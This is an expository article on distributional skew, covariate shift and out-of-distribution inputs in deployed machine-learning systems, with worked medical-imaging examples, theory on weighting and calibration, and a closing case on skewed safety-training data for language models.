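# Distributional skew and covariate shift in deployed machine-learning systems

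## What skew, covariate shift and out-of-distribution inputs are

Distributional skew and covariate shift are two mismatches between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the cases it handles in use. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples, such as chest X-rays paired with diagnoses or road images paired with the positions of pedestrians. The collection is skewed when some kinds of case have much less weight in it than they have in use, or than the harm from getting them wrong warrants. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs (covariates), such as different patients or streets, while the relation between any given input and its outcome stays the same. Out-of-distribution inputs are the extreme case, such as a child's scan sent to a system trained only on adults' scans.

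These mismatches matter for safety because a model's answer to an unfamiliar case usually has the same form as any other answer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that performed very poorly on noisy speech and were often highly confident in their errors. Some of the researchers had seen this in their own work.

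### The assumption of a single distribution

Textbook machine learning assumes that every case, past or future, is drawn independently from one probability distribution. Here x is the input (an image, a patient's record), y is the outcome to predict, and p(x,y) is the probability of the two occurring together. The training distribution, p_train, produced the training examples. The deployment distribution, p_use, produces the cases the system receives in use. The textbook assumption implies that p_train = p_use.

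Much of its practical value lies in measurement. What a hospital wants to know about a model f is its expected loss in use,

R_use(f) = E_use[ L(f(x), y) ],

where L is the cost of predicting f(x) when the truth is y, and E_use is an average over the deployment distribution. Nobody can compute that average, because nobody has the whole distribution. Developers therefore hold back some of their labelled examples, run the model on them and take the mean loss as an estimate. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, describe this as the standard practical solution, and it is a sound one as long as the held-back examples resemble the cases in use. But they normally come from the same pool as the training examples. If every scan in the pool came from one scanner, the test score describes performance on that scanner, however many scans the developers held back.

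Inputs can also fail to be independent. Successive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so ten thousand frames from one drive hold much less information than ten thousand frames each taken from a different drive. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* about robots on long tasks, whose inputs are correlated over time.

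There are two ways of splitting a joint distribution into parts, and the common types of mismatch follow from them:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input, and p(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given the input. In the other split, p(y) is the overall frequency of each outcome, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with the same outcome.

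### What changes and what stays fixed

Under covariate shift, p(x) differs between training and use while p(y|x) stays the same. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) includes an example from Amos Storkey, in which a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk associated with any given habit.

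Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Mohseni and colleagues describe a model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the summer, when few patients have it, and then used in winter, when many do. The lungs of a pneumonia patient look the same in both seasons. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country where more people walk.

Concept shift is a change in the relation p(y|x). For example, when a hospital revises its criteria for diagnosing sepsis, the same patient record gets a different label. Concept shift can also happen gradually. In another of Sinha and colleagues' examples, a delivery drone's motors wear out, and a learned model of how the drone responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate.

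The names are best read as claims about what stays fixed, because almost everything else changes in all three cases. When older patients arrive and p(x) changes, the frequency of disease usually changes too. When pneumonia becomes more common and p(y) changes, p(y|x) also changes, by Bayes' rule. The same faint shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia in January than in July. A change in the frequency of an outcome is therefore not enough, alone, to identify the type of shift. "Concept shift" is most useful as a name for changes in p(y|x) that a new base rate does not explain.

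The direction of cause helps in choosing between covariate shift and label shift. Smoking causes cancer, so it is reasonable to expect the cancer risk for a given smoking habit to stay the same when habits change. Pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray, so the appearance of the disease should stay the same when its prevalence changes. This is a judgement about the world that the data available at release seldom settle. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable, since it concerns outcomes in use, few of which are known at release. They consider untestability the worse problem for safety, because a wrong assumption could then lead to silent failures. Label shift is easier to check. If it holds, the inputs in use must be a mixture of the same classes of input as in training, in new proportions, and one can test this on the inputs alone.

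Moving a model to a new site tends to combine several types of shift. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) compares test patients from three sources. Malignant cases made up 36 of 78 at Duke, the university where the model originated, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a data set from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. Emory had a higher proportion of Black patients than the original training set. So p(x) and p(y) both differed, and there is no reason to assume that either p(y|x) or p(x|y) stayed exactly the same.

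Two further quantities say how far apart a pair of input distributions lies. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability density. The density ratio,

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x),

says how under-represented an input is in training. Suppose that children account for 1 per cent of the training distribution and 20 per cent of the scans at the hospital that buys the system, and that the two places differ in no other way. Then w(x) is 20 for every child's scan and about 0.81 for every adult's. If the training distribution has no children at all, w(x) is infinite for children and 0.8 for adults. There is a useful check in these numbers. Averaged over the training distribution, w(x) comes to exactly 1 when the training support covers everything that occurs in use, and any shortfall is the share of deployment cases that lie outside it: here 0.2, the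 children.

An out-of-distribution input is a single input drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. It often lies outside the training support, but not always. For example, a tall fifteen-year-old's scan is out-of-distribution for a system trained on adults, even though it may be indistinguishable from a small adult's. The term describes where an input came from, which may be impossible to tell from the input itself. This limits any detector, including a density model (a generative model that learns p_train(x) and can score a new input's probability under it). Usage in the literature is looser. Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no generally agreed definition of the term and that many papers leave theirs implicit. They also observe that people tend to blame "OOD data" for any failure to generalise, which makes the term close to useless as a diagnosis.

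### Thin training data and changed inputs

Skew is a fault of the training set, which has little data on cases that will occur in use. Shifted and out-of-distribution inputs arrive once the system is in use, and they can arise through no fault of the developers, for example when a hospital takes over a children's clinic two years after buying the system. Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, make much the same distinction, between data scarcity and data mismatch. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* (2022) adopts their distinction, placing imbalanced classes under scarcity and differences between patient cohorts, scanners and annotators under shift.

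Mathematically, skew in the inputs alone, with p(y|x) the same in training and in use, is a covariate shift with a large but finite density ratio, w(x). If children's scans are 20 times as common in use as in training, a child's scan has w(x) = 20 whether the developers sampled too few children or the hospital took on more of them later.

The two situations still call for different action. Developers can fix a sampling shortage before release by collecting more children's scans or giving more weight to the few they have. A change at the hospital shows up only after release, and only to someone who is monitoring the inputs. Weighting also can't help where the training distribution has no support, because there are no examples to weight. The remaining options are to collect new data, narrow the operating domain (the written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work),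 or have the system abstain, which means withholding its prediction and passing the case to a person or a fallback.

In practice, a large ratio is harder to distinguish from an infinite one than the definition suggests, because support is a property of the distribution and developers have only a sample from it. If a road scene has a probability of one in a million and the training set holds 100,000 independent scenes, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the set contains no example of it. The developers then have no more examples of that scene to train on than if the ratio were infinite.

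A more serious complication concerns groups that the inputs do not identify. Suppose the data come from several sources s, such as hospitals or regions, and the relation of outcome to input differs among them. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_s p(s|x) p(y|x,s),

and a change in the proportions of the sources alters p(y|x) even though nothing has changed within any one of them. Storkey calls this source component shift and thinks it may be the most common form of all. One of his examples is a product that comes from several factories, with the share of each depending on a retailer's supply chain. For skew the lesson is that too few examples from one group amount to a mere covariate shift only if x records whatever makes that group different. If a disease presents differently in women and the record omits sex, weighting by x will not repair a training set that is mostly men.

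A training set can also mirror its population exactly and still contain too few examples of a rare case. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000 and kills quickly without treatment, a perfectly representative set of 20,000 records will contain about two examples. The density ratio is 1 everywhere, so there is no shift for a test to detect, but the model has almost nothing to learn the condition from. Sinha and colleagues make the general point that a model may predict poorly on rare inputs that its finite training set did not represent well, even when the test and training distributions are identical. The definition of skew therefore has to mention the harm at stake as well as the frequency in use. People who know the consequences of a missed case have to decide how much weight a rare, lethal condition deserves, because comparing p_train with p_use cannot determine it.

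Such cases can be described as shift, though the description is forced. Mohseni and colleagues treat a "long-tailed" training set, in which a few classes have most of the examples, as a special case of label shift in which the test set gives every class about the same weight. Using a balanced test set this way assumes that all classes matter equally. That works for benchmarks, but a hospital would want to choose the weights itself.

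### How selection decides the type

Most training sets are a selection from some wider population, and the rule of selection determines which kind of shift results. Let s(x,y) be the probability that a case with input x and outcome y enters the training set, and let S be the share of the whole population that does. If the cases in use come from the whole population, with distribution p(x,y), then

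p_train(x,y) = s(x,y) p(x,y) / S.

If selection into the training set depends only on x, cases with the same x are equally likely to enter, whatever their outcome. The outcomes therefore keep their proportions, so p_train(y|x) = p(y|x), and the result is covariate shift. The density ratio is w(x) = S / s(x), where s(x) is the probability that a case with input x enters and S is the average of that probability over all cases. A group that enters at a twentieth of the average rate has a ratio of 20. If a research clinic enrols only patients under 65, s(x) = 0 for patients 65 and older, so the training distribution has no support there.

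If selection depends on y alone, p(x|y) stays the same and the result is label shift. Developers often select this way on purpose. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, explain that learning works best when a training set has roughly equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, which is uncommon in medicine, and that developers may therefore rebalance the data. Without a correction afterwards, the system tends to over-diagnose the rare disease. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have the disease, and the developers keep all of them but only one in 99 of the rest. The two groups become equal in size, and every patient's odds of disease rise by a factor of 99. A patient whose true risk is 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) then appears to have odds of 11 to 1, a risk of about 92 per cent.

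Selection on y can also happen by accident. Storkey mentions estimates of average driving speed from the cars that pass a fixed point on a motorway. Fast drivers pass it more often because they are fast.

When selection depends on both, p(y|x) generally changes:

p_train(y|x) = s(x,y) p(y|x) / Σ_y' s(x,y') p(y'|x).

The right-hand side reduces to p(y|x) only if, for a given x, the chance of entering the training set is the same for every outcome. Photographs of biopsied skin lesions probably violate this condition. Doctors decide on a biopsy partly from the lesion's appearance, which the photograph shows, and partly from information it doesn't show, such as the patient's history or a report that the mole has grown. If 5 per cent of lesions with a particular appearance are malignant, and doctors biopsy 80 per cent of the malignant ones and 20 per cent of the benign ones, then 17 per cent of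 the lesions with that appearance in the training set will be malignant. Weighting by appearance cannot correct this, because it doesn't change the proportion of malignant lesions within each appearance. Challen and colleagues expect that a system trained on biopsied lesions may do worse at screening the general population, though their reason is that both the lesions and the patients' risks would be different there.

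Data cleaning is a form of selection that developers can easily overlook. In Storkey's example, people who assemble a set of handwritten characters throw out the illegible ones, and some characters are more likely than others to be illegible.

Researchers disagree on terminology. Storkey uses "sample selection bias" only when selection depends on y, and calls the case without that dependence simple covariate shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines "individual selection bias" by exactly the conditions of covariate shift, with P(Y|X) the same in both distributions. It also defines "group selection bias", in which the change comes from identifiable subpopulations, and this is close to what skew means here. The term "selection bias" in a vendor's documentation is therefore ambiguous unless the vendor states what the selection depended on.

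### Other meanings of the words

"Skew" has no settled definition either. So far it has meant lopsided training data. Engineers who run models in production use "training-serving skew" for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data its serving system feeds it, including features computed differently. For example, the program that prepared the training records might have given body weight in kilograms, while the program in the live system gives it in pounds. The patients have not changed, so the remedy is to fix the code.

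In federated learning, several hospitals or many phones train one model together without pooling their records, and "skew" usually refers to differences between the participants' local data. One hospital may see mostly cancer patients and another mostly fractures, even when the combined data from all the hospitals match the population well. Statisticians call a distribution skewed when it is asymmetrical, with a longer tail on one side, as lengths of hospital stay are. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way when it lists skewed distributions beside normal, uniform and bimodal ones. A variable that is very skewed in this sense can still have the same distribution in training and in use.

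Image researchers also use "covariate shift" to mean a change of style, background or sensor that leaves the content the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs sitting in front of grass, which then receives a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. They contrast this with semantic shift, in which new classes appear, as when the same classifier, trained on dogs and cats, receives a fox. Reweighting cannot correct this error because both of the classifier's possible answers are wrong, so the best it can do is abstain.

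Image researchers' use of "covariate shift" fits the formal definition only loosely. Storkey treats changed measurement as a separate type of shift, called domain shift. An instrument records x = F(x0), where x0 is an unobserved underlying quantity, and F changes between training and use. The outcome still has the same relation to x0, but its relation to the recorded x may change because the same pixel value now represents something else. Challen and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing eye disease from optical coherence tomography (a scan that shows the layers of the retina). It worked well on scans from one machine but not on scans from another until its developers added a step that normalised each machine's data. Many papers on image recognition would call this covariate shift, but if p(y|x) has changed, methods that assume it stays fixed are no longer justified.

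### How the terms arose

Researchers studied the problem before it had its current names. Storkey credits the economist James Heckman with the first solution to sample selection bias, in 1974. The term "covariate shift" goes back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which covers situations such as sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariates in the sample are distributed differently from those in the whole population. The paper shows that when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation, the best weight for each observation in large samples is the density ratio.

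Machine-learning researchers began studying the subject seriously with a workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference, which led to a volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues three years later. They define dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and test, with covariate shift as the simpler case. Their running example is a spam filter that took years to develop, during which the spam changed. Researchers at that stage focused on predictive accuracy, and Storkey doubted that covariate shift needed special treatment when the model of p(y|x) is correct.

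Amodei and colleagues framed distributional shift as a safety problem, listing it among five practical sources of accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. They group it with failures in which the designer specified the right objective but the training data were insufficient or badly curated, or the model was not expressive enough. In their example, a cleaning robot that learned its methods on factory floors does damage with harsh cleaning materials in an office. They want a model to often perform well on the new distribution, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. The second requirement was their main addition. A system that flags the unfamiliar cases it fails on is a nuisance, but one that fails on them with high confidence may keep a wrong diagnosis from reaching a human reviewer.

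Challen and colleagues applied this framework to clinical medicine and described two causes of the mismatch. One is deficient training data, which they consider the most common cause, and the other is the use of a trained system on patients it was never meant for. Collections of "interesting cases", for example, are deficient as training data because doctors kept them for being unusual, so they misrepresent the normal run of patients. They add that the mismatch can also develop over time. In a study of models that predict acute kidney injury, the condition became less frequent over the years and the models' false positives increased. However, they also cite a sepsis detector that was trained on intensive-care patients and passed a test in a community hospital, although the settings differ enough that it might have been expected to fail.

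## What each problem does to the reliability of predictions

A test score is an average over the cases in the test set. If the mix of cases is different in deployment, the average changes, even when the model's error on each kind of case stays the same. Under covariate shift, a short formula gives the size of the change, but developers can work it out before release only if the formula's conditions hold.

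### Error in use as a weighted average

Let r(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, averaged over the outcomes that x can have. The expected loss in use is the average of r(x) over the deployment distribution. Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) turns this into an average over the training distribution:

R_use(f) = ∫ r(x) p_use(x) dx = ∫ r(x) [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] p_train(x) dx = E_train[ w(x) L(f(x), y) ].

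The loss in use therefore equals the loss on the training distribution with each case weighted by its density ratio, provided two conditions hold. First, p(y|x) must be the same in training and deployment, since otherwise r(x) changes too. Second, the training distribution must have support wherever the deployment distribution does, because the ratio is undefined where p_train(x) is zero. When both conditions hold, a fixed model's weighted average loss over a labelled sample is an unbiased estimate of its loss in use, as Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) note in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*.

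Liu and colleagues use a more general weight, the ratio of the joint densities p_use(x,y) / p_train(x,y), which remains valid when p(y|x) changes. It reduces to w(x) under covariate shift and to p_use(y) / p_train(y) under label shift. In general, though, developers can't compute it at release because they don't know the outcomes in use.

Subtracting the training loss from both sides gives

R_use(f) − R_train(f) = E_train[ (w(x) − 1) r(x) ],

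which is the covariance between w(x) and r(x) over the training distribution. So a shift raises the error only if the inputs that become more common are, on the whole, those the model handles worse. If easy cases become more common, the error falls. Skew tends to produce the harmful combination, because the inputs with little training data are often also the ones with high error.

Suppose 95 per cent of the X-rays in a training set come from scanner A and 5 per cent from scanner B, and the model is wrong on 4 per cent of A's images and 16 per cent of B's. On a test set with the same mix, the error rate is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 16 = 4.6 per cent. At a hospital that uses the two scanners equally, it is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 per cent. The density ratios are about 0.53 for A and 10 for B, and weighting the test results by them gives the same 10 per cent. The developers can calculate this from the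 hospital's mix of scanners, without any of its diagnoses, provided that each scanner's images and their relation to disease are the same at the hospital as in the test set.

The estimate is less precise than the test score, however. A test set large enough to measure performance on its own mix can be much too small to predict performance on another. With this mix, a test set of 1,000 images has only 50 from scanner B, with about 8 errors among them. The 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.3 percentage points for the reported error rate of 4.6 per cent, but about 5 points for the predicted 10 per cent.

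If 10 per cent of the hospital's images come from scanner C, which the training set lacks, and the rest are split equally between A and B, the known scanners contribute 0.45 × 4 + 0.45 × 16 = 9 percentage points of error. Scanner C adds between 0 points, if the model gets all of C's images right, and 10, if it gets them all wrong, so the overall error can lie anywhere from 9 to 19 per cent. Another million images from A and B would not narrow this range, because they give no information about the model's error on images from C. The width of the range is the share of deployment cases outside the training support. To narrow it, the developers need labelled images from C or an assumption about how much C resembles the other two.

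### Why errors collect where data are thin

The calculation takes scanner B's 16 per cent as given. Several mechanisms could have produced it, and collecting more data helps with only some of them.

One source of error is chance variation. A model has to estimate anything peculiar to scanner B from B's images alone, and the variance of an average of n independent measurements is proportional to 1/n. In a training set with 9,500 images from A and 500 from B, an average for B has 19 times the variance of one for A, if single images are equally noisy. Collecting more images from B reduces this error. The same error occurs without any shift, as in the set of 20,000 patient records with two examples of a lethal condition.

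A model can also be too simple to fit every kind of input at once. Suppose that B's images are darker than A's, and that the model has a single brightness setting θ for both, whose best value would be a for scanner A and b for scanner B. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best value, training minimises

0.95 (θ − a)² + 0.05 (θ − b)².

The minimum is at θ = 0.95a + 0.05b, which is 19 times as far from b as from a, so the loss on B's images is 361 times the loss on A's. Adding more images in the same proportions would not change θ. To reduce the loss on B's images, the developers would have to give them more weight, which would increase the loss on A's, or use a model with a separate setting for each scanner. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes the general problem. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the model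 closest to the truth on the training distribution, and this model can be drastically different from the best one for the deployment distribution.

A third mechanism is the shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome only in the training data. Liu and colleagues call this spurious correlation, meaning a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data. Suppose staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that prints a marker on each image. If the marker's presence agrees with the diagnosis of pneumonia in 98 per cent of the training images, a model that predicts pneumonia from the marker alone has an error rate of 2 per cent. At a hospital where half of the patients get the portable machine regardless of how ill they are, the same model is wrong half the time.

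The images that would reveal the shortcut show healthy patients with the marker or sick patients without it. They make up 2 per cent of the training set and about 2 per cent of any test set from the same pool. If the lungs in the image are enough to determine the diagnosis, p(y|x) is the same at both hospitals, and this is a covariate shift towards combinations that were rare in training. If the lungs are not enough, the marker is evidence about the diagnosis at the first hospital but not at the second, so p(y|x) changes as well. Shortcuts are harder to notice than a new scanner because each image can look familiar.

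Outside the region covered by its training data, a model's predictions depend on how it extends the pattern it fitted within that region. For example, the least-squares line for y = x², with training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, is y = x − 1/6. Between 0 and 1, the line is never wrong by more than 1/6. At x = 3, it predicts 2.83 when the true value is 9, an error 37 times as large as the worst one in the training range. Testing on inputs between 0 and 1 cannot reveal this larger error, however many are used.

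The line is the best possible one for the training inputs, so its value at x = 3 does not make it a bad fit. For inputs between 2.5 and 3.5, the best line has a slope of 6.

### What a correct model would gain, and why it seldom helps

Some of these difficulties disappear if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true p(y|x). Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that unweighted maximum likelihood is then asymptotically optimal under covariate shift. With enough data, and training inputs that adequately cover those seen in deployment, the difference between the two input distributions does not make the model's predictions worse.

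Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for this. Let θ* be the true parameter setting and θ any other. For each input x,

E[ log p_θ*(Y|x) ] − E[ log p_θ(Y|x) ] = KL( p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x) ) ≥ 0,

where the averages are over the true outcomes at x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The true setting is at least as good as any other at every single input, so it is also at least as good on average, whatever the frequencies of the inputs. A misspecified model has no such setting. It must trade one region against another, and the frequencies decide the trade.

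Ge and colleagues extended the result to finite samples. They proved that above a certain sample size, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the extra loss in use from estimating the parameters is at most

Tr( I_use I_train⁻¹ ) / n.

Here n is the number of training examples, Tr is the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and I_train and I_use are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely the parameters can be estimated from examples from each distribution. They also proved that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The result holds even if the density ratio has no upper bound.

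The formula implies that skew increases the extra loss of even a perfectly specified model. If a model has one parameter for scanner A and one for scanner B, each the average of some noisy measurement, the trace equals the sum of the two density ratios. The trace is 2 with no shift and about 10.5 (0.53 + 10) for the hospital with an even mix, so the developers would need roughly five times as many training images in the old proportions to reach the same extra loss as with no shift. The trace is infinite if one of the hospital's scanners has no training images.

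Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is becoming more realistic because large modern models are flexible enough to represent almost any relation. The argument has some merit, since a flexible model can fit scanner A without sacrificing accuracy on scanner B. But such a model can also represent many other functions that fit the training sample equally well. The theorem in its main form assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, and a neural network's loss doesn't, because swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged. The sample size required for the guarantee also grows with the number of parameters. Ge and colleagues also cite earlier work proving that unweighted training is suboptimal for a class of nonparametric models, whose complexity is not fixed in advance.

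According to Shimodaira, the best weights for moderate samples lie between no weighting and full weighting by the density ratio, which is less reassuring than the asymptotic result. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* treats misspecification as something that occurs in practice, including in models more flexible than the classical parametric ones.

No one can confirm from the training data alone that a model is correctly specified outside the training support. A quadratic model fitted to y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1 predicts 9 at x = 3, which is correct if the relation continues. If y instead stays at 1 for all x above 1, the training data are identical but the prediction is too high by 8. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of the process that produces y.

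### Why confidence scores do not give a warning

The model may not report low confidence on such inputs. Most classifiers compute a score f_k(x) for each class k and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(f_k(x)) by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a ReLU network, a very common type, approaches 100 per cent as an input moves away from the data. The units of such a network pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight path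 from the origin must therefore eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the differences between class scores grow linearly with distance, and the softmax turns a growing difference into near-certainty. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88 per cent. Five times as far out, the difference might be 10 and the confidence 99.995 per cent.

This is the straight-line example again, except that the line's steady growth can now be mistaken for evidence. The theorem holds in almost every direction, under the weak condition that no region gives two classes identical linear parts. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the scores by a constant, doesn't solve the problem because the differences between scores still grow without limit. Rejecting low-confidence cases doesn't help either, because the model assigns these cases high confidence.

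Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, which include the X-rays in the earlier examples, because pixel values lie in a fixed range and an image therefore cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem shows that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall with distance, but it does not show that every strange image will get a confident answer. They also show that radial basis function networks do not have this fault. Far from the training points, the scores in such a network approach zero, so with K classes the confidence approaches 1/K, which correctly reflects the lack of evidence for any class. For images, they trained ordinary networks to give all classes equal probability on noise. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image sets, with little change in test error.

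Confidence can also mislead on inputs within the training support. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Calibration, like accuracy, is an average over a distribution. Suppose the X-ray model gives every answer with 95.4 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated on the original test set, where 95.4 per cent of its answers are right, but only 90 per cent are right at the hospital with an even mix, and 84 per cent on scanner B. The model would stay calibrated under any covariate shift if it reported the true p(y|x) for each image, but passing a calibration test on the training mix doesn't show that it does.

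In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared existing methods of estimating uncertainty on a large set of shifted classification problems. They found that the traditional approach, which uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's confidence, falls short under shift, as do several other methods.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested whether later methods do better on shifts that occur naturally. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including breast density assessment on mammograms from different scanners, chest X-ray classification across two databases, and classification of tissue slides with different staining. Methods designed for shift did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones. Adding a few images unrelated to the task when adjusting the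 confidence helped single models most. Averaging several models (an ensemble) and starting from a large pretrained model also helped.

Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the original distribution. A developer who judges models by a held-out test set will therefore tend to favour the version that is less reliable after a shift. Roschewitz and colleagues also point out that the most common adjustments leave the predicted class unchanged, so they can make a wrong answer look less certain but cannot correct it.

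### What unlabelled data can and cannot rule out

Before release, developers often have inputs from the new site but no outcomes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far those inputs can go towards a guarantee. Their theorem concerns a classifier h with two possible outputs, chosen from a class H of models. With probability at least 1 − δ over the unlabelled samples,

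ε_use(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ d + 4 √[ (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ] + λ.

The left-hand side is the error rate after deployment, and ε_train(h) is the error rate on the training distribution, which is estimated on a held-out test set.

The quantity d measures how differently the two sets of inputs could affect models in H. Any two of these models disagree on some fraction of the training inputs and some fraction of the inputs in use, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions across all pairs. Calculating d doesn't require outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate such a divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The divergence is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates them perfectly.

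The square-root term accounts for having only m unlabelled inputs from each place. Here v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of H, the largest number of points that models in H can label in every possible way. The term shrinks as m increases and grows as the models become more flexible.

Finally, λ is the smallest combined error, on the training distribution plus the deployment distribution, that any single model in H can achieve. It is the one term that nobody can measure without labels from deployment. The bound is useful only if λ is small, which requires one model that predicts well on both distributions. Suppose two hospitals have the same distribution of inputs, but the second reverses the meaning of the labels. A model that is perfect at the first hospital is wrong on every case at the second, even though its training error and the divergence are both 0. The bound still holds because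 λ equals 1.

The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. In the example with two scanners, if H contains two models that agree on all of A's images and disagree on all of B's, half of d is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The bound is then at least 4.6 + 45 = 49.6 per cent, although the true error is 10 per cent. The sampling term can be even larger, at 0.57 with a dimension of only 10, a δ of 0.05 and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each place. The theorem is more useful as a list of what a safety argument has to cover, which includes λ as well as the inputs.

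The bound is loose partly because d takes the worst pair of models in the class, whereas a hospital runs one particular model. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) studies a single frozen model whose inputs drift gradually. Under certain smoothness conditions, the speed of the drift and the steepness of the model's score in that direction limit how much its expected loss can fluctuate over time. The same drift can therefore be almost harmless for one model and damaging for another. If an ageing X-ray tube makes images darker each month, for example, the answers of a model that relies on brightness will change, but not those of a model that ignores it.

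A model that ignores the drifting quantity can still become less accurate. If patients get older and the disease becomes more likely with age, a model that disregards age will keep making the same predictions even as the true risk rises. Landers uses a separate term for this effect, which making the model less sensitive to the drifting quantity does not generally reduce. The size of a shift is therefore a poor measure of its harm unless one also knows how the model and the outcome respond to it.

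### A measured case in language-model safety training

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, give unusually detailed figures on the effects of a skewed training set. They took versions of three language models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, that had no built-in safety guardrails, and trained them to refuse harmful requests. They used direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt to make the safe one relatively more probable. Their cleaned data set had 10,931 such pairs. They repeated the training with three random seeds, tested the models on three public collections of harmful prompts, and sorted all prompts by type of harm.

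Categories that each made up less than 5 per cent of the training prompts together accounted for 14 per cent of training prompts but 39 per cent of test prompts. Under standard training, the models responded harmfully to 29.7 per cent of test prompts in these categories and 16.5 per cent in the rest. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1 per cent of training prompts and 11.8 per cent of test prompts, a density ratio of between 5 and 6. The harmful-response rate for this category was 24.2 per cent.

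| Harm category | Share of training prompts (%) | Share of test prompts (%) | Harmful responses, standard training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 24.8 | 21.6 |
| Physical harm | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6 | 4.4 | 51.8 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 6.4 | 36.2 |
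| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 11.8 | 24.2 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that having less training data in a category caused the higher rates. Kumar and colleagues did not vary the amount of data in a category while holding everything else fixed, and some kinds of harm are probably harder to recognise than others. The table, which shows eight of their twelve categories, also has exceptions in both directions. The models never gave a harmful response about child sexual abuse, which made up 0.9 per cent of the training prompts, but gave harmful responses to more than half of the "other" prompts, which made up 10.6 per cent. The language model that judged the responses agreed with human annotators on 93 per cent of a sample of 200. In 13 of the 14 disagreements it had missed a harmful response, so the true rates are probably somewhat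 higher.

By the weighted-error identity, the average rate across all twelve categories is about 21.6 per cent when weighted by their shares of the test prompts and about 19.2 per cent when weighted by their shares of the training prompts. The rates for single categories range from 0 to 52 per cent, but the change of mix moves the average by little more than 2 points, so someone who saw only the two averages would conclude that the skew hardly mattered.

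Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell test prompts from training prompts. It succeeded almost perfectly on all three collections, scoring between 0.96 and 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score for telling apart two halves of the training data was 0.50. The test prompts must therefore have differed from the training prompts in style or wording, as well as in their mix of categories.

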